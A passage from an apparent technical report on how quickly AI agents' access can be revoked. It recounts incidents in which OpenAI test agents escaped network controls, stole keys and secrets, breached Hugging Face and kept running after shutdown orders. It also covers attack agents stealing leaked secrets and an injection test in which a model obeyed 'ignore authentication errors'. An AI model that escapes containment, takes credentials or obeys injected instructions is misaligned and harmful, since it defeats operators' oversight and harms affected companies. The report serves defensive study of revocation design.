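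By 16 July, Hugging Face had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution. It doesn't say when it took these steps, so the revocation latency can't be calculated for this incident either.

Faster revocation could have prevented only a small part of the intrusion. The agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, long before the probable time of detection. By noze's count, they carried out 1,130 actions on 13 July, about 6% of the total. If Hugging Face detected them that day, an instant response could have prevented at most those actions. They included downloading private source code shortly before 01:00, but Hugging Face may not have detected the agents by then.

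The damage to customers was limited. Hugging Face found that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the test (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*).

### OpenAI's alerts

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that on 27 June, staff investigated an alert and traced the activity to a hacking test, but decided that they did not need to stop the test. The agents reached the internet 11 days later.

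Stopping that test might not have been enough. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July and then rebuilt the server they had taken over. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet just after midnight. They later got past OpenAI's network controls through a different, previously unknown weakness. Revoking the credentials did not change what the agents were trying to do or close every route out.

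On 19 July, OpenAI's staff took 5 hours and 34 minutes to investigate an alert and begin stopping the test. During that time, agents read 956 secrets from the company's own secrets store and created an administrator account. Both happened before the order to stop, so propagating it faster would have prevented neither.

Some access remained after OpenAI began stopping the test. Staff deleted the administrator account more than seven hours later, although OpenAI does not say how much of that time they spent finding it. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using that family of research models had been shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another one and shut it down. To revoke an agent's access completely, an operator needs a list of everything running as well as a fast way to stop it.

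OpenAI also did not know that agents had stolen a signing key from the internal server on 13 July. Six days later, agents built on a different model found stolen key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make a new administrator credential, which the server accepted. The ability to replace a signing key in one second would not have helped, because nobody had yet ordered a replacement.

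On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them, and the companies began to realize they were investigating the same incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face several days earlier to ask whether it was itself a victim. If Hugging Face had relied on OpenAI to report the stolen credentials, they would have stayed valid for at least a week after the intrusion ended.

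### ARTEX: five minutes from search to theft

In the third incident, the AI agent belonged to the attacker from the start, so the defender could revoke the credentials the agent had found but not its own. The incident is relevant here because it shows how little time a defender may have.

ARTEX is an open-source framework whose AI agents plan and carry out attacks to reach a goal set by a person. A developer published it in July 2026 for authorized security testing. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that attackers were using it within weeks. In early November, Microsoft described an agent that searched the code-sharing site GitHub, found an application's leaked secret and used it to sign in to Entra. The agent began taking data from Azure Key Vault five minutes after it started the search. Help Net Security's *AI agents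 now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) adds that the agent corrected some failed requests without human help and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

The accounts don't report how long the secret had been public, when anyone detected the attack, when the owner decided to revoke the secret, or how long the revocation took. The five minutes cover only the attack, and Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that this was a single case, not an average. The accounts also differ on which tool was used, though this doesn't change the attack's speed. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed this case to AI agent software in general and did not name ARTEX, while Help Net Security describes it as part of an ARTEX campaign.

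Faster propagation could have helped here, but only if detection and decision had also been very fast. Suppose an alarm had gone off after one minute and software had immediately ordered the revocation. The theft would have failed if Key Vault had blocked the agent within a few seconds, but if that had taken five minutes, as it often did with Exchange in ERNW's tests, the agent would already have been taking data.

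The actual delay could have been much longer than five minutes, and even an immediate alarm might not have prevented the theft. Key Vault does not appear to support continuous access evaluation, so a token the agent already held could have kept working for up to 90 minutes after the owner deleted the secret.

The owner's best chance to revoke the secret was before the attack, when it was public but the agent had not yet found it. A revocation ordered the previous day would have worked even if it took an hour to spread. GitHub automatically scans public repositories for secrets and alerts their owners, as Infobae explains, but the owner still has to revoke the secret, not just delete it from the code. In a test by the security company GitGuardian, which Help Net Security describes, an AI agent found eight of nine secrets planted in a simulated repository, including a key that had been removed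 from the code immediately after it was added. The agent began looking for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds, even when its instructions did not mention them, though the model refused to use what it found.

### How much time defenders have

Defenders probably have more than five minutes in most attacks. The FBI reported on 13 November that some ARTEX intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that this figure describes the fastest cases, not the average. In three hours, a team could take an hour to notice the attack and another to decide what to do, and still have time for the slowest Google key deletion that Aikido measured. But if the team took 12 days to detect the attack, as Salesloft did, the speed of deletion would hardly matter.

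Microsoft gave the same three-hour figure for some attacks by Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. In October 2026, the group used application credentials stolen from ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software, to get into its customers' Microsoft systems. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes. The attackers also added their own secrets, set to expire in 2028. Revoking the stolen credentials alone would not have removed them from systems where they had done this.

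Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes another case, in which an automated attack made more than 100 attempts to delete a victim's cloud storage accounts, with the main destructive sequence lasting about seven minutes. If someone had ordered a revocation at the first attempt and it had taken five minutes to work, about 70% of the attempts would still have gone ahead, assuming an even pace. Locks and deletion protection blocked some of the attempts and, unlike revocation, did not depend on anyone noticing the attack. The attacker had also spent about 15 and a half hours exploring the victim's systems with a second stolen identity, which may have given defenders much longer to detect the intrusion.

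AI attack tools can be easier to detect than a careful human intruder. Storm-0940 made as many as 2,900 failed password attempts a minute, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says such tools "trade stealth for speed", though it warns that future tools may be quieter. Even a noisy attack can go unnoticed if nobody is monitoring the right system. When a security researcher's ARTEX agent escaped from a test and took customer data from the software company WorkOS, the company acknowledged it was slow to detect the unauthorized requests.

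## Agent credentials that lapse on their own: heartbeats and action limits

In most of the systems described so far, a revocation order works only once it reaches the verifiers. Credentials that lapse unless renewed, such as leases and six-day website certificates, don't depend on such an order. Two researchers proposed versions for AI agents in 2026. In Deochake's design, a sub-agent's credential stops working within seconds if its parent agent stops sending a signed signal. In Parakhin's, a credential stops working after a fixed number of actions. Deochake tested the design with small groups of agents, while Parakhin's results come from a simulation.

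### How a heartbeat credential works

Suppose the retailer's refund agent creates five sub-agents, one for each country the company serves. To keep them from outliving their parent, as the coding assistant's 50 sub-agents did, the refund agent regularly signs a short message called a heartbeat, and a sub-agent can't use its credential without a recent one:

1. When the parent creates a sub-agent, it issues a key and a credential. The credential contains a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, computed from the sub-agent's name and the parent's public heartbeat key. It therefore works only with heartbeats from that parent.
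2. The parent divides time into numbered 10-second periods. In each period it signs the period's number and sends the signed heartbeat, which is 168 bytes long, to its sub-agents.
3. When a sub-agent calls a service, the service's verifier sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs this number together with its latest heartbeat, and sends back the signature, the heartbeat and the credential.
4. The verifier looks at its own clock and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than three periods old.
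5. If the heartbeat is recent enough, the verifier checks the parent's signature on it, the fingerprint in the credential and the sub-agent's own signature.

The operator can then revoke access without sending a message. Once the operator stops the parent, the parent signs no more heartbeats, and the last one soon becomes too old to accept. A verifier can enforce this even if it has lost contact with everything else, because it needs only its clock and the parent's public key, which it stored earlier.

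The design also makes a stolen sub-agent key less useful, because the thief needs a steady supply of new heartbeats as well. In one test, a thief held a copy of a sub-agent's key and a stored heartbeat. While the parent was running, the verifier accepted both the thief and the real sub-agent. It refused both of them 13.2 seconds after the parent stopped.

### Where the 40 seconds come from

After its parent stops, a sub-agent can keep working for a time W ≤ F + H + E. F is the freshness window, the maximum age at which a verifier accepts a heartbeat. H is the interval between heartbeats, and E is the largest clock error between parent and verifier. With a freshness window of 30 seconds, a heartbeat every 10 seconds and accurate clocks, the bound is 40 seconds.

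The sum includes the interval H because verifiers count in whole periods. Suppose the parent signs its heartbeat at the start of a period, at 14:00:00, and the operator stops the parent immediately afterwards. The verifier accepts that heartbeat during the same period and the next three, until 14:00:40. If the operator had stopped the parent at 14:00:09, the heartbeat would still have expired at 14:00:40, 31 seconds later. A verifier whose clock is five seconds slow would accept the heartbeat for five seconds longer, so clock error adds to the delay.

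A sub-agent that has the latest heartbeat therefore keeps its access for 30 to 40 seconds, or 35 on average. Deochake's results table gives the range as 0 to 40 seconds, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is.

The measurements fit the formula well. The delay was 39.2 seconds against a bound of 40. With a heartbeat every two seconds, it was 7.8 seconds against a bound of 8. In a test with three levels of agents, the lowest one lost access after 8.16 seconds, 0.16 seconds over the 8-second bound. Delays in the test itself could explain an excess that small.

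### A 90-fold gain over one-hour tokens

Deochake reports that heartbeats cut the longest time a sub-agent can outlive its parent by a factor of 90, from 3,600 seconds to 40. The 3,600 seconds assumes a token that lasts an hour and that nobody can revoke sooner. The average time falls from 30 minutes to 35 seconds, a factor of about 51.

The gains are much smaller against other baselines. The factor is 7.5 against five-minute certificates, which Deochake also considers, and 8 against the slowest of ERNW's measurements of Microsoft's continuous access evaluation. AWS stops accepting a deleted key in about four seconds, so a 40-second heartbeat bound is about ten times as long. A verifier that queries the issuer on every call is faster still. Deochake lists this method, OAuth introspection, as leaving a gap of 15 to 60 minutes, but that is true only if the verifier can't reach the issuer or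 doesn't ask.

A token that lasts 40 seconds would have the same worst case as the heartbeats, but for 1,000 sub-agents an issuer would have to renew 25 such tokens a second. With heartbeats, the parent signs one message every 10 seconds however many sub-agents it has, and sending it to 1,000 of them takes about 17 kilobytes a second. Heartbeats also let the sub-agents keep working while the issuer is down. These are good reasons to use heartbeats, but an operator who already has fast, reliable push would gain little speed from them.

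### Tests with live agents

The largest test of a whole hierarchy used 49 agents on four levels: one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. Deochake chose settings that bounded the delay at 20 seconds, then stopped the root. All 48 other agents lost access within 16 seconds. The lowest level took no longer than the others, although delays could have added up across levels if each agent had kept signing until its own access lapsed. Preventing that buildup requires a verifier to check more signatures for each additional level.

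A test compared heartbeat credentials with ordinary tokens, using five workers that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and called tools continuously. After the parent stopped, workers with one-hour tokens made another 175 calls in the 45 seconds that the test ran. At that pace they would have made about 14,000 before the tokens expired. Workers with heartbeat credentials made 48 calls over 11.9 seconds and then no more.

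Readers of the paper's abstract could easily miss those 48 calls, because it reports zero tool calls after revocation under prompt injection, a figure that applies only once the last heartbeat is too old. The workers together made about four calls a second, so the recommended 40-second settings would allow about 160 calls. A thief's script making 100 calls a second could make 4,000 in that time.

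The injection test is more convincing. Deochake told a worker to ignore authentication errors and continue. When the only defence was safety rules inside the agent's own software, the worker made 20 more successful calls after revocation. With heartbeats, the model still followed the injected instruction and tried ten times, but the verifier refused every attempt, because a model that has been persuaded to ignore its rules still can't produce its parent's signature.

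The checks added 0.71% to the running time of five programming tasks, or 139 milliseconds in nearly 20 seconds. Each check took about 6.5 milliseconds, which is negligible when the model takes between one and nine seconds to decide on its next call. For software making 100 calls a second, it would be most of the time between calls. A version in Rust, a faster programming language, took only 0.26 milliseconds. All the tests ran in a sandbox on a single workstation, so they provide little evidence of how reliably heartbeats would arrive across a large company's network.

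### Stolen keys, wrong clocks and lost heartbeats

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), which deals with agents that replace or copy themselves, accepts that heartbeats can shut down a whole hierarchy within a known time, but only under Deochake's assumptions about timing and keys. The assumption about keys is the more serious one, because a thief who copies the parent's heartbeat key can sign heartbeats indefinitely, even after the real parent is stopped. The operator then has to reach every verifier, as with a stolen issuing key.

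Deochake proposes keeping the key in a secure enclave, hardware that signs with a key without revealing it. The parent's heartbeat key is derived from its identity key, so the enclave probably has to protect both. Even then, an attacker who controls the parent's software may not need a copy of the key, because the hijacked parent can keep requesting signatures. The 40 seconds begin only after the operator finds the parent and stops it. If the workload that OpenAI overlooked for six days had any sub-agents, they would have kept their access throughout.

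Cutting off a single sub-agent is harder than cutting off all of them. Deochake suggests that the parent stop sending it heartbeats while its siblings continue to receive them. But the parent signs the same heartbeat for all its sub-agents, without naming a recipient. A hijacked sub-agent could get a copy from a sibling, or from a service that a sibling has called, since every request contains one. The parent could instead sign a separate heartbeat for each sub-agent and include that sub-agent's name. At Deochake's measured speed, signing 1,000 of them would take about 50 milliseconds every 10 seconds, so this fix seems to need little computation.

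Clock error matters mainly when a verifier's clock is slow. With a clock 30 seconds slow, the revocation delay rose from 40 seconds to 70. A fast clock makes heartbeats look older than they are, so revoked agents lose access sooner, but valid agents can lose it too. Ordinary network time services keep clocks within about a tenth of a second of each other, so errors this large should be rare unless somebody tampers with the clock.

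Lost heartbeats cause wrongful denials. The verifier can't distinguish a parent that has stopped from one whose messages aren't arriving, so it refuses requests in both cases. Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents over 100 heartbeats. When the network lost 10% of messages at random, verifiers wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. But real losses tend to cluster, and a 40-second outage would stop every sub-agent at once.

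An operator can reduce wrongful denials without lengthening the revocation delay by sending heartbeats over two independent routes. Deochake also proposes giving sub-agents a few heartbeats in advance, and says this doesn't weaken safety either. But a sub-agent that already holds the next three heartbeats can keep working for up to 70 seconds after its parent stops, unless the operator reaches the verifiers and has them reject the parent's key.

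### Sub-agents that work for more than one principal

Stopping a parent shuts down everything below it. That is right if the sub-agents exist only to serve that parent, but in many systems several parents share them. Suppose the retailer's refund agent and its billing agent both send work to the same fraud-checking agent, which uses a database agent. If the operator revokes access for the refund agent and everything below it, fraud checks for billing stop as well.

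Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose revoking a single delegation instead, in this case the one from the refund agent to the fraud checker. An agent should lose its authority only if every chain of delegation leading to it used the one withdrawn. If G is the network of all delegations, e is the withdrawn one and reach(G) is the set of agents that a chain of delegations connects to a trusted starting point, the agents to revoke are:

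reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

These are the agents that had authority before the withdrawal and have none after it. The fraud checker keeps its authority because the billing agent's delegation still connects it to a starting point. The database agent keeps its authority for the same reason.

To test the rule, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They selected 320 withdrawals in which a shared agent still had another parent. Their rule kept the shared agent working in every case, while revoking the whole tree always shut it down. The test confirms that the software applies the rule correctly, but both results follow from how the rules work, and the 320 cases probably cover only about 16 distinct situations because each combination was run 20 times.

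Shared components seem to be common. Liu and colleagues examined 47 workflow graphs from 28 other developers' applications and found that 31 had a component with more than one parent. The links in such code don't always pass on authority, so the share of workflows with this problem may be lower.

Revoking too little is more dangerous than revoking too much, and the tests found this mistake too. A company that revokes only the agents in its own records can miss sub-agents that another company runs on its behalf. Of 1,960 withdrawals, 880 should have affected an agent at another organization. In all 880, a revocation confined to one organization left at least one agent with authority it should have lost.

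Software that calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately can also leave an agent with authority it should have lost. The fraud checker stays authorized if the operator withdraws only the refund agent's delegation or only the billing agent's, because the other remains. If the operator withdraws both at once, the software may calculate that neither withdrawal affects the fraud checker, which then keeps its authority although nobody is delegating to it any more. In random networks, calculating the effects separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of the combinations tested. Operators are especially likely to withdraw several delegations together during an incident.

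The rule assumes that any one parent's approval is enough, and it would need changing where an agent needs approval from two. It also assumes that the shared agent is still trustworthy. If the hijacked refund agent has passed malicious instructions to the fraud checker, leaving the fraud checker running for billing lets the attack continue. The operator should then revoke the fraud checker itself and accept the disruption. (The speed of delivery is outside the scope of *VERA*, so verifiers that haven't yet received a withdrawal will go on accepting the old authority.)

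Heartbeats could support this kind of selective revocation. Deochake's credentials each belong to one parent, so the fraud checker could hold one credential from the refund agent and another from the billing agent. When the refund agent stopped, only the credential from that agent would lapse. But the fraud checker would have to use the right credential for each job, or it could finish the attacker's refund work under the billing agent's authority.

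### Limiting actions instead of time

A heartbeat limits how long a revoked agent can keep working but not how much it can do in that time. If an agent takes v actions a second and its credential remains valid for T seconds after the revocation order, it can take up to v × T unauthorized actions. Parakhin calls this product the velocity vulnerability.

Parakhin proposes replacing the time limit with a limit of n actions, after which the agent has to ask the issuer for a new credential. The issuer refuses if the operator has revoked the agent's access. An agent that has used k of its n actions when the operator revokes access can take at most n − k more, however fast it works.

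*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation white paper, had already suggested limiting credentials by the number of operations, so that the damage stays predictable when revocation is late. It calls revocation across chains of delegated tokens largely unsolved. Parakhin added a proof and tested the limit in the same simulated scenario, at 100 actions per time step. In that scenario, expiry had allowed 6,000 unauthorized actions and immediate push had allowed 500.

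| Method | Setting | Unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Credential lasts 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Lazy checks | Agent's access checked every 23 steps | 2,400 |
| Immediate push | Order takes 5 steps to arrive | 500 |
| Action limit | n = 50 | 50 |

The action limit allowed 120 times fewer unauthorized actions than expiry. Like the 90-fold gain for heartbeats, this factor depends on the settings. A credential that lasted half a step would also have allowed only 50 actions. (The figure for lazy checks is also less tidy than it looks. Parakhin describes it as exactly matching the formula, but with the five-step network delay the formula gives 2,800.)

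An action limit may not help at all with slow agents. In another scenario, ten agents at a bank each had a 50% chance of acting in any step. With a limit of 60 actions, they took 32 unauthorized actions on average, compared with 30 under expiry and 15 under immediate push. Expiry did well partly because the credentials had only 20 steps left when the order came. The limit of 60 was also very loose, because each agent would need about 120 steps to reach it.

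An agent that acts five times a day would take ten days to use 50 actions, and a thief could keep a stolen credential unused for months. Action-limited credentials therefore also need an expiry date. The bound is then the smaller of n and v × T.

### What independence from speed costs

Parakhin's proof that the number of unauthorized actions doesn't depend on the agent's speed is correct, but faster agents put more load on the issuer. At 100 actions a second with n = 50, an agent needs a new credential every half second. A thousand such agents would send the issuer 2,000 requests a second, compared with about 17 if their credentials lasted 60 seconds.

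This is the same factor of 120 by which the action limit reduced the damage. With a time limit of T seconds, an agent that takes v actions a second can take v × T unauthorized actions and renews 1/T times a second. With a limit of n actions, it can take n unauthorized actions and renews v/n times a second. The product of the two numbers is v in both cases, so if the agent's speed is known and constant, halving the possible damage always doubles the number of renewals, and neither kind of limit is more efficient.

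The action limit has a real advantage when the speed changes. Suppose the retailer's refund agent normally takes one action a second. A 50-second credential and a 50-action credential then allow the same damage and need the same number of renewals. If a thief copies the credential and runs a script at 100 actions a second, the time limit allows 5,000 unauthorized actions and the action limit still allows 50. The operator gets this protection without any extra load in normal use. (A cap on the agent's speed, combined with expiry, would have a similar effect.)

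Renewals also slow the agent down. Parakhin puts the overhead at 2% for n = 50, but this counts one renewal per 50 actions and ignores how long the renewal takes. If each action takes 10 milliseconds and a renewal takes 80, 50 actions take 580 milliseconds instead of 500, which is 16% more. The agent could avoid the wait by requesting its next credential early, but it would sometimes have almost two credentials' worth of actions available, so it could take nearly 100 actions after being revoked.

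*SAGA* (2025) describes a working system with both kinds of limit. To contact another agent, an agent gets a one-time key from a central provider and exchanges it for a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. Once the token reaches either limit, the agent has to ask the provider for another key, and the provider refuses if the other agent's owner has blocked the requesting agent. The provider issues only one key at a time so that a compromised agent can't stockpile them.

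The system adds a delay of (R + c) × ⌈m/Q⌉, where R is the time for a round trip to the provider, c is about 7 milliseconds of cryptographic work, m is the number of requests and Q is the limit per token. The brackets mean rounding up, so ⌈m/Q⌉ is the number of trips needed. With a limit of ten requests and computers on three continents, this added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took from 28 seconds to six minutes. Like the heartbeat tests, this suggests that frequent renewal would add little to the running time of agents that spend most of their time generating text. It would slow fast scripts proportionally much more.

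### Who keeps the count

In Parakhin's simulation, each agent counts down its own remaining actions and requests a renewal at zero. A thief's script would ignore that count, so the verifiers have to keep it instead. If the retailer's verifiers in Frankfurt, Virginia and Singapore each count separately, a token limited to 50 actions can be used for 150.

The verifiers could share one count, but then they would have to contact the same place on every action. They could check for revocation there at the same time, which would make the action limit unnecessary for revocation. Or the issuer could divide the 50 actions in advance, for example 20 for Frankfurt and 15 for each of the others. This would keep the total at 50 without any contact between the verifiers, but the agent might run out of actions in one place while it had some left in another.

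*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) sends every tool call through a single gateway, which checks for revocation and tracks how many actions remain. The action limit is therefore mainly a crude way to restrict an agent that nobody has revoked yet. In one test, tokens with only a time limit and an action limit let through eight calls before running out. The full system blocked all three malicious calls and allowed the legitimate ones. Its checks include whether the recipient of a payment came from a trusted source or from something the agent had read.

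### How limits add up

Parakhin's bound applies to each credential separately. A revoked agent with ten credentials, each limited to 50 actions, can still take 500. Delegation can multiply the total further. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent allowed to buy one item asks two sub-agents to buy it and gives each permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. Suresh and Gao require that a sub-agent's limit be no higher than its parent's, but that rule alone would not stop a parent with 50 actions from giving 50 to each of ten sub-agents.

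To keep the total down, Zhou and Zhang suggest that the system reserve part of a shared limit before each action. It has to check what remains and make the reservation in one indivisible step, or two sub-agents could both claim the last item. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to delegation by deducting a sub-agent's limit from its parent's.

Xu and colleagues also show how an agent can exceed a limit by accident. Suppose a user approves one transfer of $500, and the issuer grants a single-use token. The transfer goes through but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent asks again. If the issuer has recorded only that the first token was used, it may grant another, and the agent sends a second $500. Their solution is to keep a permanent record of each approval and check it no matter how many tokens the agent requests. A central ledger with the same records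 protected against repeats just as well, so the protection comes from the records rather than the token's design. The bank also has to recognize a repeated request, or a retry after a crash could still pay twice.

The same record shows whether a revocation came in time. Revoking an approval and starting the approved action are both entries in it, so their order is never in doubt, and the revocation blocks the action only if it comes first. But every action then depends on the record being available, just as the verifier that queries the issuer on every call depends on the issuer.

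A fixed total on an agent's actions matters most before anyone has noticed an attack. Parakhin's limit doesn't help during that time, because the issuer renews a hijacked agent's 50 actions on request until the operator orders it to stop. In the Salesloft case, detection took 11 or 12 days. If the retailer allows its agent 200 refunds a day, with no renewal on request, a hijacked agent has to stop at 200 even if nobody has noticed the attack. The disadvantage is that a legitimate agent also has to stop there on an unusually busy day, until someone approves more.

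### When one action is too many

An action limit caps the number of unauthorized actions but not their effect, so an attacker with 50 actions left can choose the 50 most harmful ones. Parakhin acknowledges this and leaves attackers who choose their actions strategically as an open problem.

For actions with a price, the operator can also limit the cost. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes tokens that state the highest cost allowed for an action. The AI model can only propose actions, and a separate program carries out only those with a valid token. If circumstances change after the system approves an action, and it now carries more risk than the token allows, the program won't perform it. The system must then reassess the action, refer it to someone with more authority, or choose a safer alternative.

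With a maximum of $20 per refund and 50 refunds per credential, a revoked agent could pay out at most $1,000 on that credential. The loss from leaked medical records or a deleted backup is much harder to estimate in dollars. For actions that risk this kind of harm, even a limit of n = 1 may be too high, and the operator needs a check before each one.

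## When a revocation is complete: a 16-server experiment

An operator who revokes an agent's access usually gets a success message. It may come from the issuer, which has only updated its own records, or from a service that has received the order but not yet acted on it. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang built a system to show how misleading such messages can be. Every early sign of success was genuine, yet half of the verifiers kept accepting the revoked agent's calls.

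### Six stages

In this system, the issuer sends each revocation to a receiver, a service that stores the order and passes it on to several gateways. Each gateway stands in front of a tool and does the verifier's job. Liu, Yu and Zhang divide the order's path into six stages:

- C0: The issuer records the revocation.
- C1: The sending service puts a signed notice in a lasting queue.
- C2: The receiver acknowledges the notice.
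- C3: The receiver checks the signature and stores the notice.
- C4: Every gateway starts refusing the agent's calls and returns a receipt.
- C5: The agent's calls have no further effect through any gateway during a set observation period.

They define completion as follows:

Complete(e, W) = C0(e) and, for every gateway g in G(e), both C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W)

Here e is the permission, W is the observation period and G(e) is the set of gateways that might accept the permission. Stages C1 to C3 do not appear in the formula because they only show that the order is on its way. Evidence for C5 has to come from the tools themselves, such as a list of the files on a server, because a faulty gateway might report a refusal and still let the call through.

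Parecki's draft standard for revoking all of a user's tokens also separates accepting a request from completing it, and lets the issuer send a notice on completion. That notice means only that the issuer has finished its own work, so an operator could receive it while gateways elsewhere were still accepting the agent's calls.

### Why the first four stages prove too little

Suppose a program has to decide whether a revocation is complete using only evidence from C0 to C3, and the same system can run in two ways. In one run, every gateway gets the order and refuses all later calls. In the other, the connection between a receiver and one gateway fails, the gateway keeps using its stored permission, and a call takes effect.

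The two runs differ only after C3, so the issuer's record, the queue, the acknowledgement and the receiver's stored copy are the same in both. The program therefore has to give the same answer both times, and whether that is "complete" or "not complete", it will be wrong about either the run with the failure or the run that worked. A cleverer program would do no better, because the evidence doesn't contain the information it needs.

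Gilbert and Lynch's proof of the CAP theorem works in much the same way.

The operator can establish that access has ended either by collecting evidence from the gateways and tools or by relying on a stronger assumption about how the system behaves. For example, if gateways refuse any agent whose heartbeat is too old, the operator can stop the heartbeats, wait 40 seconds and conclude that access has ended without collecting any receipts. That conclusion depends on the clocks being accurate and the gateways' software working correctly.

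### Hiding the failure

Liu, Yu and Zhang tested this on 16 rented Amazon servers. Eight were gateways. The other eight ran the login server Keycloak, its database, two receivers, a file service, a database service, a program that made the agent's calls, and a program that caused the fault. Receiver A was responsible for four gateways and receiver B for the other four.

In each run, Keycloak logged a user out and sent both receivers a signed notice in the CAEP format. The test program then made 225 calls through the gateways. Each call that got through would create a file or add a database row. The researchers counted these effects by inspecting the files and the database directly.

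The fault was a single firewall rule on receiver B that blocked its messages to its four gateways. Keycloak could still reach the receiver, and the agent's calls could still reach the gateways and tools.

| Condition | Runs | Receiver B stored the notice | Receipts from B's gateways | Calls that took effect in each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60 | Yes | 4 | 0 of 225 |
| Fault | 60 | Yes | 0 | 112 of 225 (49.78%) |
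| After removing the fault | 60 | Yes | 4 | 0 of 225 |

Each condition had 60 runs, 30 on each of two separate sets of 16 servers. In every faulty run, receiver B stored the notice and acknowledged it to Keycloak. An operator who timed the acknowledgements would have recorded a successful revocation, but access through B's gateways would have lasted until someone repaired the connection or the permission expired.

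The 49.78% figure results from the experiment's design. The test program assigned calls to the eight gateways in rotation, so 112 of the 225 went to receiver B's four gateways. All 112 got through, and none of the others did. If B had served only one gateway, the share would have been about an eighth. Repeating the test 60 times shows that the setup behaves consistently, but does not measure how often connections like this fail in real companies. The experiment does show that anyone who checks only the first four stages can miss such a failure.

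The researchers also reproduced the failure with different policy software, Open Policy Agent, so it does not depend on their own gateway code. Keycloak was not at fault either, because it correctly recorded that the receiver had accepted the notice.

### A live agent

Liu, Yu and Zhang also tested how an agent reacts to being refused, which a fixed list of calls cannot show. They used an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a set of test tasks for agents that use tools. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and worked on ten tasks involving files and databases. The researchers let it make one call, held back the result until they had revoked its access and both receivers had the notice, and then let it continue.

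| | Normal revocation | Revocation with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Later calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Effects on files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The agent usually gave up after one or two more calls when the gateways refused it, but made about 19 on average when they did not, counting only the runs where it continued. The two totals therefore come from different sequences of attempts, and their ratio would be meaningless. There were also fewer effects than calls, presumably because many calls only read data.

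The experiment tested one small model on ten tasks. The agent completed its task in only 4 of 60 runs, and those 60 runs included 20 with no revocation. The low completion rate matters less than it might seem, because an agent that fails at its task can still change files, and 16 of the 20 faulty runs produced at least one change after the revocation.

### Getting an answer from the gateways

Nothing prompted Keycloak to retry the notice, because the receiver had acknowledged it. Receivers can also request notices from Keycloak, and this worked in a separate test. But it might not help here, because a notice sent directly is no longer available to request once the receiver has acknowledged it. The sender would have to keep the notice pending until the gateways' receipts arrived, or the missing receipts would have to trigger a repair.

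In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, Liu, Yu and Zhang compared two ways of getting around a blocked route. One sent revocation notices directly and let gateways get missed ones from each other. The other had gateways regularly check a shared log. With a fifth of the direct routes blocked, gateways that could share notices accepted an average of 0.9 calls after the revocation, compared with 51 for those that checked the log. With half blocked, the averages were 1.7 and 51.

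The repairs took 9.5 messages per gateway in the harder case, compared with 6 for the log. The researchers had set a limit of 8.1 in advance, so they count this as a failure. An operator might well accept a few extra messages to prevent about 49 unauthorized calls per gateway.

The researchers also wrote a monitoring program that gathers the receipts and checks the effects. Before it starts, the operator fixes the list of gateways, the calls to watch and the observation period. If an unauthorized call gets through, it remains a violation even if a receipt arrives later.

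The researchers tested the program on eight prepared cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that accepted C3 as proof of completion was wrong in seven cases. A rule that waited for every gateway's receipt was wrong in five, because the observation period was still open, evidence about effects was missing, or an unauthorized call had got through. The full check made no mistakes, but the researchers had chosen the cases to expose these errors.

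Recording the receipts took 3.8 seconds for 1,024 gateways, because the program saved them one at a time. That is short compared with a revocation that takes minutes, but it would take up most of a five-second target.

### Work that outlives the token

Work that the agent set up earlier may take effect after the observation period in C5 ends. In the retailer's case, every verifier was refusing the agent by 14:35. If the operator had watched until 15:00 and seen no refunds, the revocation would have met all six conditions, but the batch of refunds queued at 14:20 would still have gone out at 18:00.

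Zhu and Wang describe several ways for an agent's authority to outlast its token:

- A queued job may wait for hours until a worker program picks it up. The worker may use its own credentials, so the agent's token plays no further part.
- A scheduled task can start new work at a set time, even if the agent that created it no longer exists.
- A derived credential is one that the agent obtained using its original token. Revoking the original does not necessarily revoke it.
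- A reservation sets aside something such as money or stock. The service may complete the transaction later without checking the token again.

The operator therefore has to check the list of queued jobs and also find the timers that will create new jobs and the credentials that could authorize them.

### Cancelling a task and revoking its authority

An operator dealing with a hijacked agent needs to cancel its tasks and revoke its token. Cancelling tells a service to stop a particular task, while revoking withdraws the permission behind it. An agent whose task has been cancelled can start another if its token still works, and a task that a service has already accepted may continue after the token is revoked.

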